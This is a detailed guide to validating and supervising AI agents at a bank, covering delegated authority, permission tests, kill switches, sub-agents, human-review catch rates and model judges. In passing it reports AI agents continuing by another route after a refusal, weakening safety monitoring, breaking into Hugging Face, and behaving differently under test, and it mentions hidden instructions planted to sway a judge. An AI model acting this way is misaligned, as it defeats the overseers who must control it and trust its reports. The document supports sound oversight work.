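An agent that performs as well as staff on average can still do serious harm with one action the bank never meant it to take. Banks manage the same risk with employees by delegating authority in writing. A junior loan officer might be allowed to approve loans of up to $50,000 alone, but have to send larger ones to a manager and have no power to lend to relatives. A bank can set out an agent's delegated authority (what it may do without further approval) in the same way, including what it may pass to other agents.

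Agents are only partly comparable to employees. The FSB's June draft suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final guidance drops that advice and warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An employee with a backlog of hardship requests knows that she may not clear it by granting them all, even if no rule forbids it. For an agent, the bank has to write such limits down and, where possible, enforce them in software.

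### Writing down what the agent may do

For the hardship agent, the validator might expect a table like this one.

| Action | Authority | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the loan named in the request | Permitted | The agent's login |
| Email the borrower | Permitted | The email tool, which accepts only the address on file |
| Postpone payments | Permitted up to two per loan in 12 months | The loan system |
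| Ask the collections agent to pause calls | Permitted up to 30 days | The collections system |
| Postpone a third payment | Needs an employee's approval | The loan system, which holds the entry until someone approves it |
| Refuse a request on a loan above $25,000 | Needs an employee's approval | The email tool, which holds the reply |
| Change an interest rate or write off debt | Forbidden | The login, which lacks the right |
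| Change its own permissions, instructions or logs | Forbidden | Separate administrator accounts |

Any action missing from the table should count as forbidden until the agent's owner adds it. The conditions for approval also have to be precise. Reuters reports that the FSB's final guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A third postponed payment is a clear trigger, but "unusual cases" is too vague because nobody could show that the agent had missed one.

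Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. The list starts with reading data and ends with moving money, filing regulatory reports, changing access rights and creating further agents. They add that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent considerably riskier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions by everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting. A bank could word its table the same way, so the head of loan servicing can check it without understanding the software.

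### Whether a control is well designed and whether it works

A control can fail because its design is wrong or because it does not operate as designed. Suppose the loan system limits the agent to two postponed payments per request. The limit may hold in every test, but a borrower who writes three times in a year could have six payments postponed. Applying the limit per loan over 12 months corrects this design fault.

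*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which studies public reports of incidents with coding agents, includes an example of the opposite fault. A user had capped a schedule at 17 runs, and it started 116. The cap was a sensible control that didn't work. (The count comes from the user's own audit of the logs, and nobody reproduced the fault independently.)

The validator should review the design first, because a perfect operating record is of little use if the control covers the wrong thing. For each harmful result on the list, the validator asks which control would prevent it and what would happen if that control failed. The validator then tests operation by triggering each control on a copy of the bank's systems with the live settings, and checks live records to see whether the control worked there too. Hsu and colleagues want the record to show where the evidence for each control came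 from: a measurement, the running configuration, a document or the owner's statement. This makes it easier to spot conflicts, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the login can also write.

### Access rights, limits and approval points

To test access rights, the validator exports the permissions of the agent's login from every system the agent can reach and compares them with the table above. The bank's documents are not enough, because a login can inherit rights from a group. The hardship agent's inventory entry lets it read any personal loan, although it needs only the loan named in the request. The FSB applies the principle of least privilege to agents and their sub-agents, so each should have only the permissions its task requires. The entry is too broad by that standard, and the table narrows it.

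The validator then runs a short script on the test copy, using the agent's login to attempt each forbidden action. Asking the agent to attempt them would be a weaker test, because the language model would usually refuse to change an interest rate, for example, and the permissions would go untested. If the script succeeds, only the model's judgement protects the bank. Testers should also try to push the agent itself outside its limits, as the FSB suggests, to learn how often the bank would have to rely on the permissions.

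The most useful tests of a limit are at its boundary. The loan system should accept a second postponed payment and reject a third. The validator repeats the test after a lost confirmation and with two requests about the same loan arriving together, since the system might check both requests before it has counted either.

A limit on each transaction does not limit the total. The invoice payment agent may pay up to $10,000 per invoice and makes 2,000 payments a day, so it could spend $20 million a day, against its usual $6 million, without exceeding its authority. A daily cap of $7 million would allow for a busy day and block any payments above that total. For agents that execute transactions, the FSB also suggests human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value, or having a person execute the payment.

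At an approval point, the validator checks that the system holds the action until somebody approves it and treats silence as a refusal. The system must also carry out the action that was approved. If an employee approves a third postponed payment for June and the agent then changes the month to July, the approval should lapse. The validator also tests refusals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. When the hardship agent is refused, it should end the attempt and return the case to staff.

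Testing one action at a time can miss a harmful combination. Suppose the hardship agent reads an internal note that the bank suspects a borrower of fraud, copies it into a case summary, and later attaches the summary to an email to the borrower. The table permits it to read the file and to email the borrower, but together these steps disclose the suspicion. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorisation failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

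The proposed remedy is software that records which sources went into each document and checks the combined effect before an action takes place. It detected 89.2% of 120 test violations. When it also blocked actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The software blocks an action if the record of its history is incomplete, because an incomplete record cannot show that the action is safe. A bank without such a tool can still test whole workflows and inspect what they finally send outside the bank.

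### Escalation, logs and shutdown

When an agent refers a case, somebody has to receive it in time and understand it. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring whether the agent refers the right cases, how long staff take to acknowledge a case and take proper control of it, how much information reaches them, and what the agent does in the meantime. The validator might give the hardship agent 50 requests that it must refer and 50 that it should handle alone. If it refers 46 of the first group and five of the second, it misses 8% of the cases it must refer and unnecessarily refers 10% of those it should handle alone.

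Average waiting times can hide long delays. Suppose staff answer half of all referrals within four hours but take eight days to answer one in 20. A borrower with $310 due in six days would miss the date if her referral were among the slow ones. The validator should therefore report the slowest cases and compare them with the borrowers' deadlines.

Escalation also determines how many staff the bank needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. At 1,000 requests a month, the first system would need 96 more reviews.

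The log has to record who took each action. JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB's consultation asks for approaches that distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software. If an agent uses an employee's login, the log can't make that distinction. When the agent has its own identity, the validator can reconcile the log with the systems it describes. If the loan system contains 412 schedule changes under the agent's identity and the log has only 409, the validator needs an explanation for the difference.

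The software around the language model should write the log, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The agent should not be able to edit or pause the log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. The bank should therefore set the permissions on the agent's login to block such changes, whatever the agent's instructions say.

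The FSB uses "kill switch" for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the consultation, asks for tested deactivation and notes that the FSB itself concedes that reversing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". The validator activates the switch on the test copy under a normal workload and measures the time until the last action takes effect. The test should include queued tasks, tasks due to start overnight, and half-finished tasks, such as a new payment schedule that the agent has entered but not yet explained to the borrower.

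Staff response time matters more than the speed of the switch. The invoice agent pays out $6 million in an eight-hour day, or $12,500 a minute. If staff take 20 minutes to notice a fault and decide to stop the agent, and the switch takes another five minutes to work, the agent pays out $312,500 in that time. Halving the switch's delay would save about $31,000, while halving the time staff take to notice and decide would save $125,000. A useful drill therefore starts with an unannounced alert to whoever is on duty.

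Some agents need a fallback for when they are shut down. If an agent that screens card payments for fraud shuts down, the bank has to let every payment through, decline them all, or use simpler rules. The validator should test the chosen fallback as carefully as the off switch.

If the hardship agent is unavailable, staff decide the requests by hand. At 1,000 requests a month, or about 48 per working day, and 20 minutes each, this takes 16 hours a day, which two full-time employees could just manage. But if they have not decided a case by hand for a year and now need 30 minutes for each, they will finish 32 a day, and the backlog will grow by 16 a day. The bank can measure how long staff take by switching the agent off for a day while nothing is wrong.

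### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the hardship agent creates a sub-agent to read payslips. The sub-agent works on the hardship agent's authority, and the bank can define its powers for the task as

*authority for the task* = *A* ∩ *D* ∩ *B*

where *A* is what the first agent may do, *D* is what it may pass on, *B* is what the second agent may do, and ∩ means the actions that all three sets have in common. If the hardship agent may read loans and postpone payments but may pass on only the reading, the sub-agent may only read, even if its own login would permit more.

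A sub-agent should not have more power than the agent that created it. The validator tests this by using the sub-agent's login to attempt everything it should not be able to do. A shared login template could easily break the rule. For example, if the bank's platform gives every new sub-agent a login that can change interest rates, the hardship agent, which cannot change them, can create a sub-agent that can. Limits should also apply to each loan rather than to each agent. Otherwise, three sub-agents that may each postpone two payments could postpone six on the same loan.

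A request to the collections agent works differently, because that agent belongs to another department and acts on its own authority. It should check whether the hardship agent may request a pause in calls, and for how long. If the collections agent accepts any instruction from inside the bank, the hardship agent in effect has all of its powers. The validator can send the collections agent requests that the table permits and some that it forbids, such as pausing calls for a year, and check that the agent refuses the forbidden ones.

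Hsu and colleagues warn that several agents together can carry out an action that none of them is permitted to take alone. For example, one might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it. The validator therefore has to test the whole chain and check that suspending the first agent cancels any access it has passed to the others.

An agent cannot be accountable for a decision, so a person has to answer for each part of the chain. The head of loan servicing should answer for the hardship agent and its sub-agents, and the head of collections for what the collections agent agrees to do. Every log entry should include the number of the original request and the identity of each agent involved. The validator can then choose 20 accounts on which calls have stopped and trace each one back to a borrower's request and a responsible manager. If the trail ends at the collections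 agent, the bank cannot show who authorised that agent to stop the calls.

### What a test without breaches proves

Suppose the hardship agent stays within its authority in all 300 trials of a test. If it breaches its authority with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

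*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%, which would mean 100 breaches a day at 10,000 comparable actions a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the limit to one breach a day, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without a breach. For one breach in a year of 250 working days, it would need 7.5 million.

If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, they may count as only 30 independent trials, like the repeated tasks in the stability tests. In that case, the upper limit is 9.5%.

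The formula suits the agent's choices, which vary from run to run, better than it suits a software limit. If the loan system rejects a third postponement once, it will probably reject 299 identical requests too, so repeating the test proves very little. To test a software limit, the validator should instead vary the action, the tool and the state of the account.

Combining the two kinds of control is much more effective than testing either one for longer. If the agent attempts a forbidden action at most 1% of the time, and the software lets through at most 1% of those attempts, at most one action in 10,000 is a breach. But this assumes that the failures are independent and that the software fails at random. If an administrator has accidentally given the agent's login too much access, the software will let every attempt through, and the bank could again have up to 100 breaches a day.

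### Testing the human reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while the agents work, because nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. But supervision can also fail. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation, and a bank should evaluate its own human review in the same way.

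The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no prompt). An employee makes an error of commission by accepting the agent's recommendation to grant a third postponement to a borrower whose payslip shows no loss of income, and an error of omission by ignoring a suspicious case because the agent did not refer it.

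Checking approval logs takes little effort and can reveal a serious problem with human review. Hsu and colleagues look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Suppose 5% of the hardship agent's proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 1%. Even if every rejection is correct, they catch only a fifth of the errors. A normal-looking log is less informative, because a reviewer can spend five minutes on a case and still check the wrong thing.

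A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The bank plants wrong proposals among the real ones, and software prevents the planted ones from taking effect whatever the reviewer decides. Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. If 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, reviewers would then miss errors in about 1.5% of all its proposals (0.05 × 0.30). Across the interval, that figure ranges from 0.9% to 2.3%.

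That estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. A misspelt name is easier to notice than a misread policy clause, and if reviewers catch only 40% of real errors, 3% of all proposals will be errors that get through. The bank should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes its agent has made and report the catch rate for each type.

Planting too many errors may make reviewers unusually alert. Adding 40 to a month's 1,000 real proposals raises the share that are wrong from 5% to nearly 9%, while spreading the 40 over four months keeps it below 6%. The validator also has to count how often reviewers reject correct proposals, since somebody who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. The result describes the control as a whole and is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers. If two employees each see 20 planted errors and catch 14, the confidence interval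 for each one's detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%.

### Experiments on human review

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that closely resembles a seeded-error test. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

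*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy well below the level without AI. It adds that people defer to the software more when its answer is harder to check. This is a problem for banks, which tend to send people the cases that are hardest to check. One remedy would be to have the reviewer calculate the borrower's fall in income before the screen shows the agent's figure.

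In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed, or contained a silent defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. A reviewer at the bank might similarly confirm that a schedule adds up without checking whether the borrower qualified for it.

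The approval screen a reviewer sees also makes a difference. Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of it and gave each volunteer 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
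| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain, because the interval for the difference includes zero after statistical adjustment. The two screens did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved seven of 30 with each.

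Where unsafe requests are rare, even the best screen would lead people to refuse far more legitimate requests than unsafe ones. If 100 requests in 10,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would stop 76 of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. In practice they would probably refuse fewer legitimate requests, because people who seldom see an unsafe request stop expecting one, but they would also miss more of the unsafe ones.

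Outside the laboratory, people often stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not explain what the action would do. These are reports of failures, so they do not show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so a bank should not treat a long record of approvals as evidence that an agent deserves more authority.

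According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks, and research has only begun to explore how people oversee AI at work. Results from radiologists and volunteers may not apply to loan officers. The experiments give good reason to distrust an untested reviewer, but the bank needs to seed errors in the work its own staff review to find out how many they catch.

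### Choosing a form of oversight

Regulators have begun to express similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to retain overall accountability. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the form of the June recommendations to the limits of human review at scale. Yet the FSB's final guidance calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. The two positions are compatible if banks reserve human review for the decisions where it is most useful.

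The June draft lists six common forms of oversight. Each has a weakness that the validator can test for.

| Form | What people do | Likely weakness | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | They approve by habit when there are many | Seeded errors |
| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | Their attention fades, or no alert reaches them | Unannounced drills |
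| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI monitoring | They miss whatever the monitor misses | Seeded errors for the monitor |
| Human in command | Decide the agent's autonomy and limits | They learn of harm to individuals late | Tests of the limits; tracing single cases |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the agent | They act only after damage has begun | Timed shutdown |
| Contestability | Hear customers' appeals | Customers rarely appeal errors in their favour | Appeals against known errors |

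The FSB suggests keeping a human in the loop where accuracy matters more than speed. Approving 10,000 actions a day at 33 seconds each would take 92 hours, or about 12 people working full-time. Such repetitive work leads people to approve requests automatically. If the hardship agent needs approval for only 50 requests a month, two employees can examine each one properly.

Monitoring costs less, but the OCC's definition of a human on the loop, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, requires active monitoring with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who receives a weekly report does not qualify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes, with approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable customers and monitoring for the rest. For the hardship agent, software would block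 actions that are never allowed, an employee would approve large refusals and third postponements, and staff would monitor a sample of everything else.

An AI monitor can examine every action without tiring, but if it runs on the same language model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes. The validator should give the monitor and the staff the same planted errors and compare which ones each misses. A monitor that finds 80% of the errors adds little if staff miss the same 20%.

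The FSB also suggests setting triggers for changing the form of oversight. If the catch rate for third postponements fell below 60%, for instance, the bank could require a second approval. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together miss 9% if they worked independently. But the second reviewer may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved the case, so the bank should hide the first decision and measure the pair's catch rate with a new set of planted errors.

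## What makes the challenge effective: independence, competence and influence

A validation team that repeats the developers' work catches few extra errors. Tests protect the bank only if the people who run them want to find faults, know where to look and can make the lending department act on the results. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC called these conditions incentives, competence and influence.

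### Separate reporting lines

Suppose the hardship agent's validator reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on launching the agent by June. In May, the validator finds that the agent sometimes postpones payments without reading the policy. Even without being told to, she can call the problem minor or delay until July the tests that might uncover more. Moving her to the chief risk officer's department removes much of the pressure to do so.

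In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC generally wanted validators to have no stake in the result, but they wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They let developers do some of the validation work as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks. They also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

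In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve goes a little further and now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, calls this a more flexible approach to independence. The change is one of emphasis, because the agencies still warn about misaligned incentives between developers and validators.

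Under the flexible view, a small bank whose only two agent experts both build agents can have each test the other's work. But anyone can check a reporting line when a review starts, while a lack of rigour may stay hidden until an approved agent goes wrong. For high-tier agents, a bank that can afford a separate reporting line should keep one.

Which line of defence a team belongs to depends on its job, not its title. In one of the FSB's case studies, a bank created a central AI group that reports directly to the chief executive. The group sets priorities, coordinates deployment across the business and makes sure risk and compliance standards apply consistently. Even if it writes good standards, its job is to get AI into use, so somebody else has to challenge the agents it helps to launch.

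Incentives can also make validators too cautious. A validator is blamed if an agent she approved fails, but not if borrowers wait months for a useful one. Paying her for each fault she finds would make this worse. A senior colleague could instead re-examine a sample of her reviews, including refusals, and judge whether the evidence supported each decision.

### Reusing the builders' tests

A validator in a separate department can still lose her independence by reusing the developers' test material. Suppose the hardship policy refers to pay before tax, but the developers think it means pay after tax. They put this mistake in both the agent's instructions and the answer key. The agent passes every test, and passes again when the validator reruns them. She has confirmed that the agent does what its developers intended, without checking whether they understood the policy.

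Ahmadi Achachlouei found similar problems in the software that scored his five scripts. Three earlier versions passed all their own checks (15, 41 and 62) despite nine defects. In one defect, the installed credit model reused the code of the reference meant to check it, so both would have made the same mistakes. In another, the comparison never ran the model under test, so it always reported a match.

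AI-assisted reviews that Ahmadi Achachlouei led himself found all nine defects, which shows that builders can find their own mistakes. But three reworded hints that give away the answers still pass all 64 checks in the current version. He concludes that catching such leaks takes independent reviewers who actively look for them.

The hardship agent's validator can still use the developers' tests to save time, but she should first answer a sample of the requests herself from the policy, without seeing the developers' answers. If six of her 60 answers differ from theirs, somebody has made a mistake or the policy is unclear. She can also introduce a fault into a test copy of the agent, for example by raising its limit to three postponed payments. If the developers' tests still pass, they do not test the limit.

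### Language models as judges

Many banks will want a language model to help review their agents' work. If an employee needs six minutes to read one of the hardship agent's trajectories, reading all 1,000 in a month takes 100 hours. A bank with 200 agents, each producing that many trajectories, would need 20,000 hours a month, or about 125 full-time employees. An AI judge could read every trajectory overnight and find rare errors that a monthly sample of 100 would miss. The FSB suggests that institutions look for ways to automate performance assessment as their uses of AI multiply.

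An automated judge agrees with experts more on some questions than on others. The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked models almost correctly but rated the newer ones far too highly. Questions of professional judgement are probably harder, because no file contains the answer. Ahmadi Achachlouei warns that automated judges do not establish whether the evidence supports a claim. In his design, software checks only the format of a response and its references, and two people assess the content.

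A bank should expect a model judge to be more reliable when checking whether an email gives the right dates than when deciding whether a refusal was reasonable. It should also avoid letting a model judge its own work, since Epoch AI's study of its own tasks found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Shared errors are harder to avoid. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random from the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

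Suppose the hardship agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 requests. A judge that misses 10% of errors, regardless of their cause, would miss five. If the judge misreads the policy in the same way as the agent in 30 of the 50 cases, it would miss all 30, plus about two of the other 20. The bank would then have about 32 undetected errors, and the judge's report could falsely reassure it. Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* raises the same objection to using AI to monitor AI, and asks for evidence that such oversight works. It offers an argument but no data, though the bank can easily test the point by planting errors of the kind its agent makes.

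A judge from a different supplier is a sensible precaution, though the correlations that Kim and colleagues found mean it will not remove the problem. The bank also needs a sample that people have scored. With it, the validator can correct the judge's figures:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the agent's true error rate, *q* the share of cases the judge flags, *s* the share of real errors it flags and *f* the share of correct cases it flags. If the judge flags 8% of all cases, 70% of real errors and 5% of correct cases, the true error rate is about 4.6% (0.03/0.65). If it flags only 50% of real errors, the true rate is 6.7%.

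The sample that staff score must include cases the judge accepted, since those contain the errors it missed. In the 4.6% example, the judge accepts 920 of 1,000 cases, and about 14 of those are wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted cases would contain no errors about 22% of the time, making the judge look perfect. The bank therefore needs a larger sample or planted errors to measure *s*.

The judge should have no power to approve anything. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's design, an agent that assists validators may propose findings and tests, but it may not waive a test, set a finding's severity or close a finding. The design also treats developers' documents as evidence, never as instructions, because someone could hide a sentence in a file to make the judge report no faults. The validator can plant such a sentence to test whether the judge follows it.

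### The skills a review needs

A single validator is unlikely to have every skill needed to review the hardship agent. Somebody has to know lending well enough to see when a refusal that follows the policy will still push a borrower into default. The team needs a security specialist who can test permissions by writing a script to attack a login, and a statistician who can work out how many runs are needed to support a claim. It also needs somebody who knows how language models can mislead a tester, for example by behaving differently when they detect a test.

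The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for validators with technical expertise and familiarity with the business that uses the model. They called the developer an important source of information but said validators could not treat it as objective. The FSB recommends evaluators from several disciplines for AI outputs with no single right answer. A team that has spent ten years on credit models will probably have good statisticians but too few people who can break into a system.

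A bank can hire outside specialists, but under SR 26-2 it should oversee their work. The bank should also check what else they sell, because a consultancy that helped build the agent, or hopes to build the next one, has a stake in the result of the validation.

Internal audit can test the whole team's competence by giving the validators a copy of an agent with known faults. If they find six of ten, the four they missed show which skills the bank needs to hire for or train. Ten faults are too few to estimate the team's general detection rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

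### What suppliers withhold

Even a skilled team cannot examine material that a vendor withholds. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in SR 26-2 that vendors may withhold their code, data and methodology, but says that the principles of model risk management still apply. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. SR 26-2 does not cover the hardship agent, but a validator faces the same problem with the agent's language model and can use similar methods.

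| What the supplier may withhold | What the bank can test instead | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Accuracy on confidential cases that the supplier has never had | How the model treats types of borrower missing from those cases |
| Weights | Whether changing a decisive fact changes the decision | Why the model gave a particular answer |
| The model's full reasoning | Whether its stated reasons match the facts it received | Whether it recognised the test |
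| Results of internal safety tests | Whether testers can push the agent outside its limits | Faults that appeared earlier in development |

These tests are a good substitute for checking whether the agent can do a particular job, because the bank owns the cases and knows the answers. They are poor at predicting what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried, where controls outside the model help more. For example, if the agent's login cannot change an interest rate, the bank is protected from that action even if it knows little about the model.

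The FSB lists other controls for AI that is hard to explain, including tighter limits on use, comparison with a challenger system, stress tests and closer human oversight. If these cannot reduce the risk to a level the institution accepts, the FSB suggests considering a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs less well. For the hardship agent, the alternative could be the program that reads a web form and applies the 30% rule.

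Devin argues that a vendor's assurance, such as a certificate, may support a firm's governance without proving that the firm is right to rely on the system. He wants the firm itself to hold evidence about individual decisions where its reliance is material.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

People with access to a supplier's own records can answer some questions that a bank cannot. Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models that were almost ready for release, often on restrictive terms. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

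Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external tests of a finished model fall short. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and nobody can test those from outside.

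In October, METR began work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" and says evaluators should be experts in how evaluations go wrong and hold no equity in the company. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives further terms of the arrangement, which covers six METR employees.

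OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Transluce, a research nonprofit, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December.

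| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can see | Internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Getting more information | Anthropic encourages its employees to share it as they would with colleagues | Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides |
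| What they can publish | Their own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto | Their own report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can have redacted | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
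| What they can do about redactions | Say publicly whether they consider them justified | Say publicly whether they affected the conclusions; give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the participating staff. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. They too may explain publicly what limited their work.

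Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the programme much more restrictive than the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme is much more restrictive than promised.

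Inside access can give a reviewer detail that a public report omits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From one of Anthropic's indicators, METR calculated that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.4. A bank that reads only a supplier's public summary has the same difficulty telling such figures apart.

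Access does not guarantee independence or influence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic likens METR's access to that of the examiners whom supervisors place in large banks, but those examiners get their authority from the law. Gyges's verdict is still too harsh, because a critical report that Anthropic cannot block could change what customers and governments do. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

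A validation team can use these assessors' reports as evidence about a supplier. It should read the terms of access before the findings and check which model versions the assessors examined. METR and Transluce will not have examined the hardship agent's tools, instructions or permissions, so the bank still needs its own tests.

### From a finding to a decision

Validators' influence determines whether their findings lead to changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to raise problems with senior staff. They also said a bank could show this influence by pointing to models it had changed because of validation.

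Validation of an agent can end in one of four decisions. The hardship agent could receive any of them, depending on what the validator found.

| Decision | Example of a finding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent passes every test at the level of authority requested | It starts work, with live sampling and revalidation triggers |
| Approval with limits | It handles reduced hours well but makes mistakes when a borrower has two jobs | Software sends every request from a borrower with two jobs to staff |
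| Delay | The developers tested 60 tasks when they needed 218 | They run the missing tests while the agent works in shadow mode |
| Refusal | The agent adds nothing to a simple program and brings more risk | The department uses the program or submits a new design |

A limit on an agent's use has little effect if it exists only in the approval letter. If the letter excludes borrowers with two jobs but the agent still receives their requests, the bank has in effect approved the agent without that limit. The validator should test the limit before launch like any other control, and the approval should state what evidence would justify lifting it.

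The FSB describes a large international bank whose trading business was developing a machine-learning model to replace one that did not use AI. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, including on stability. Its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, and its complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the old one.

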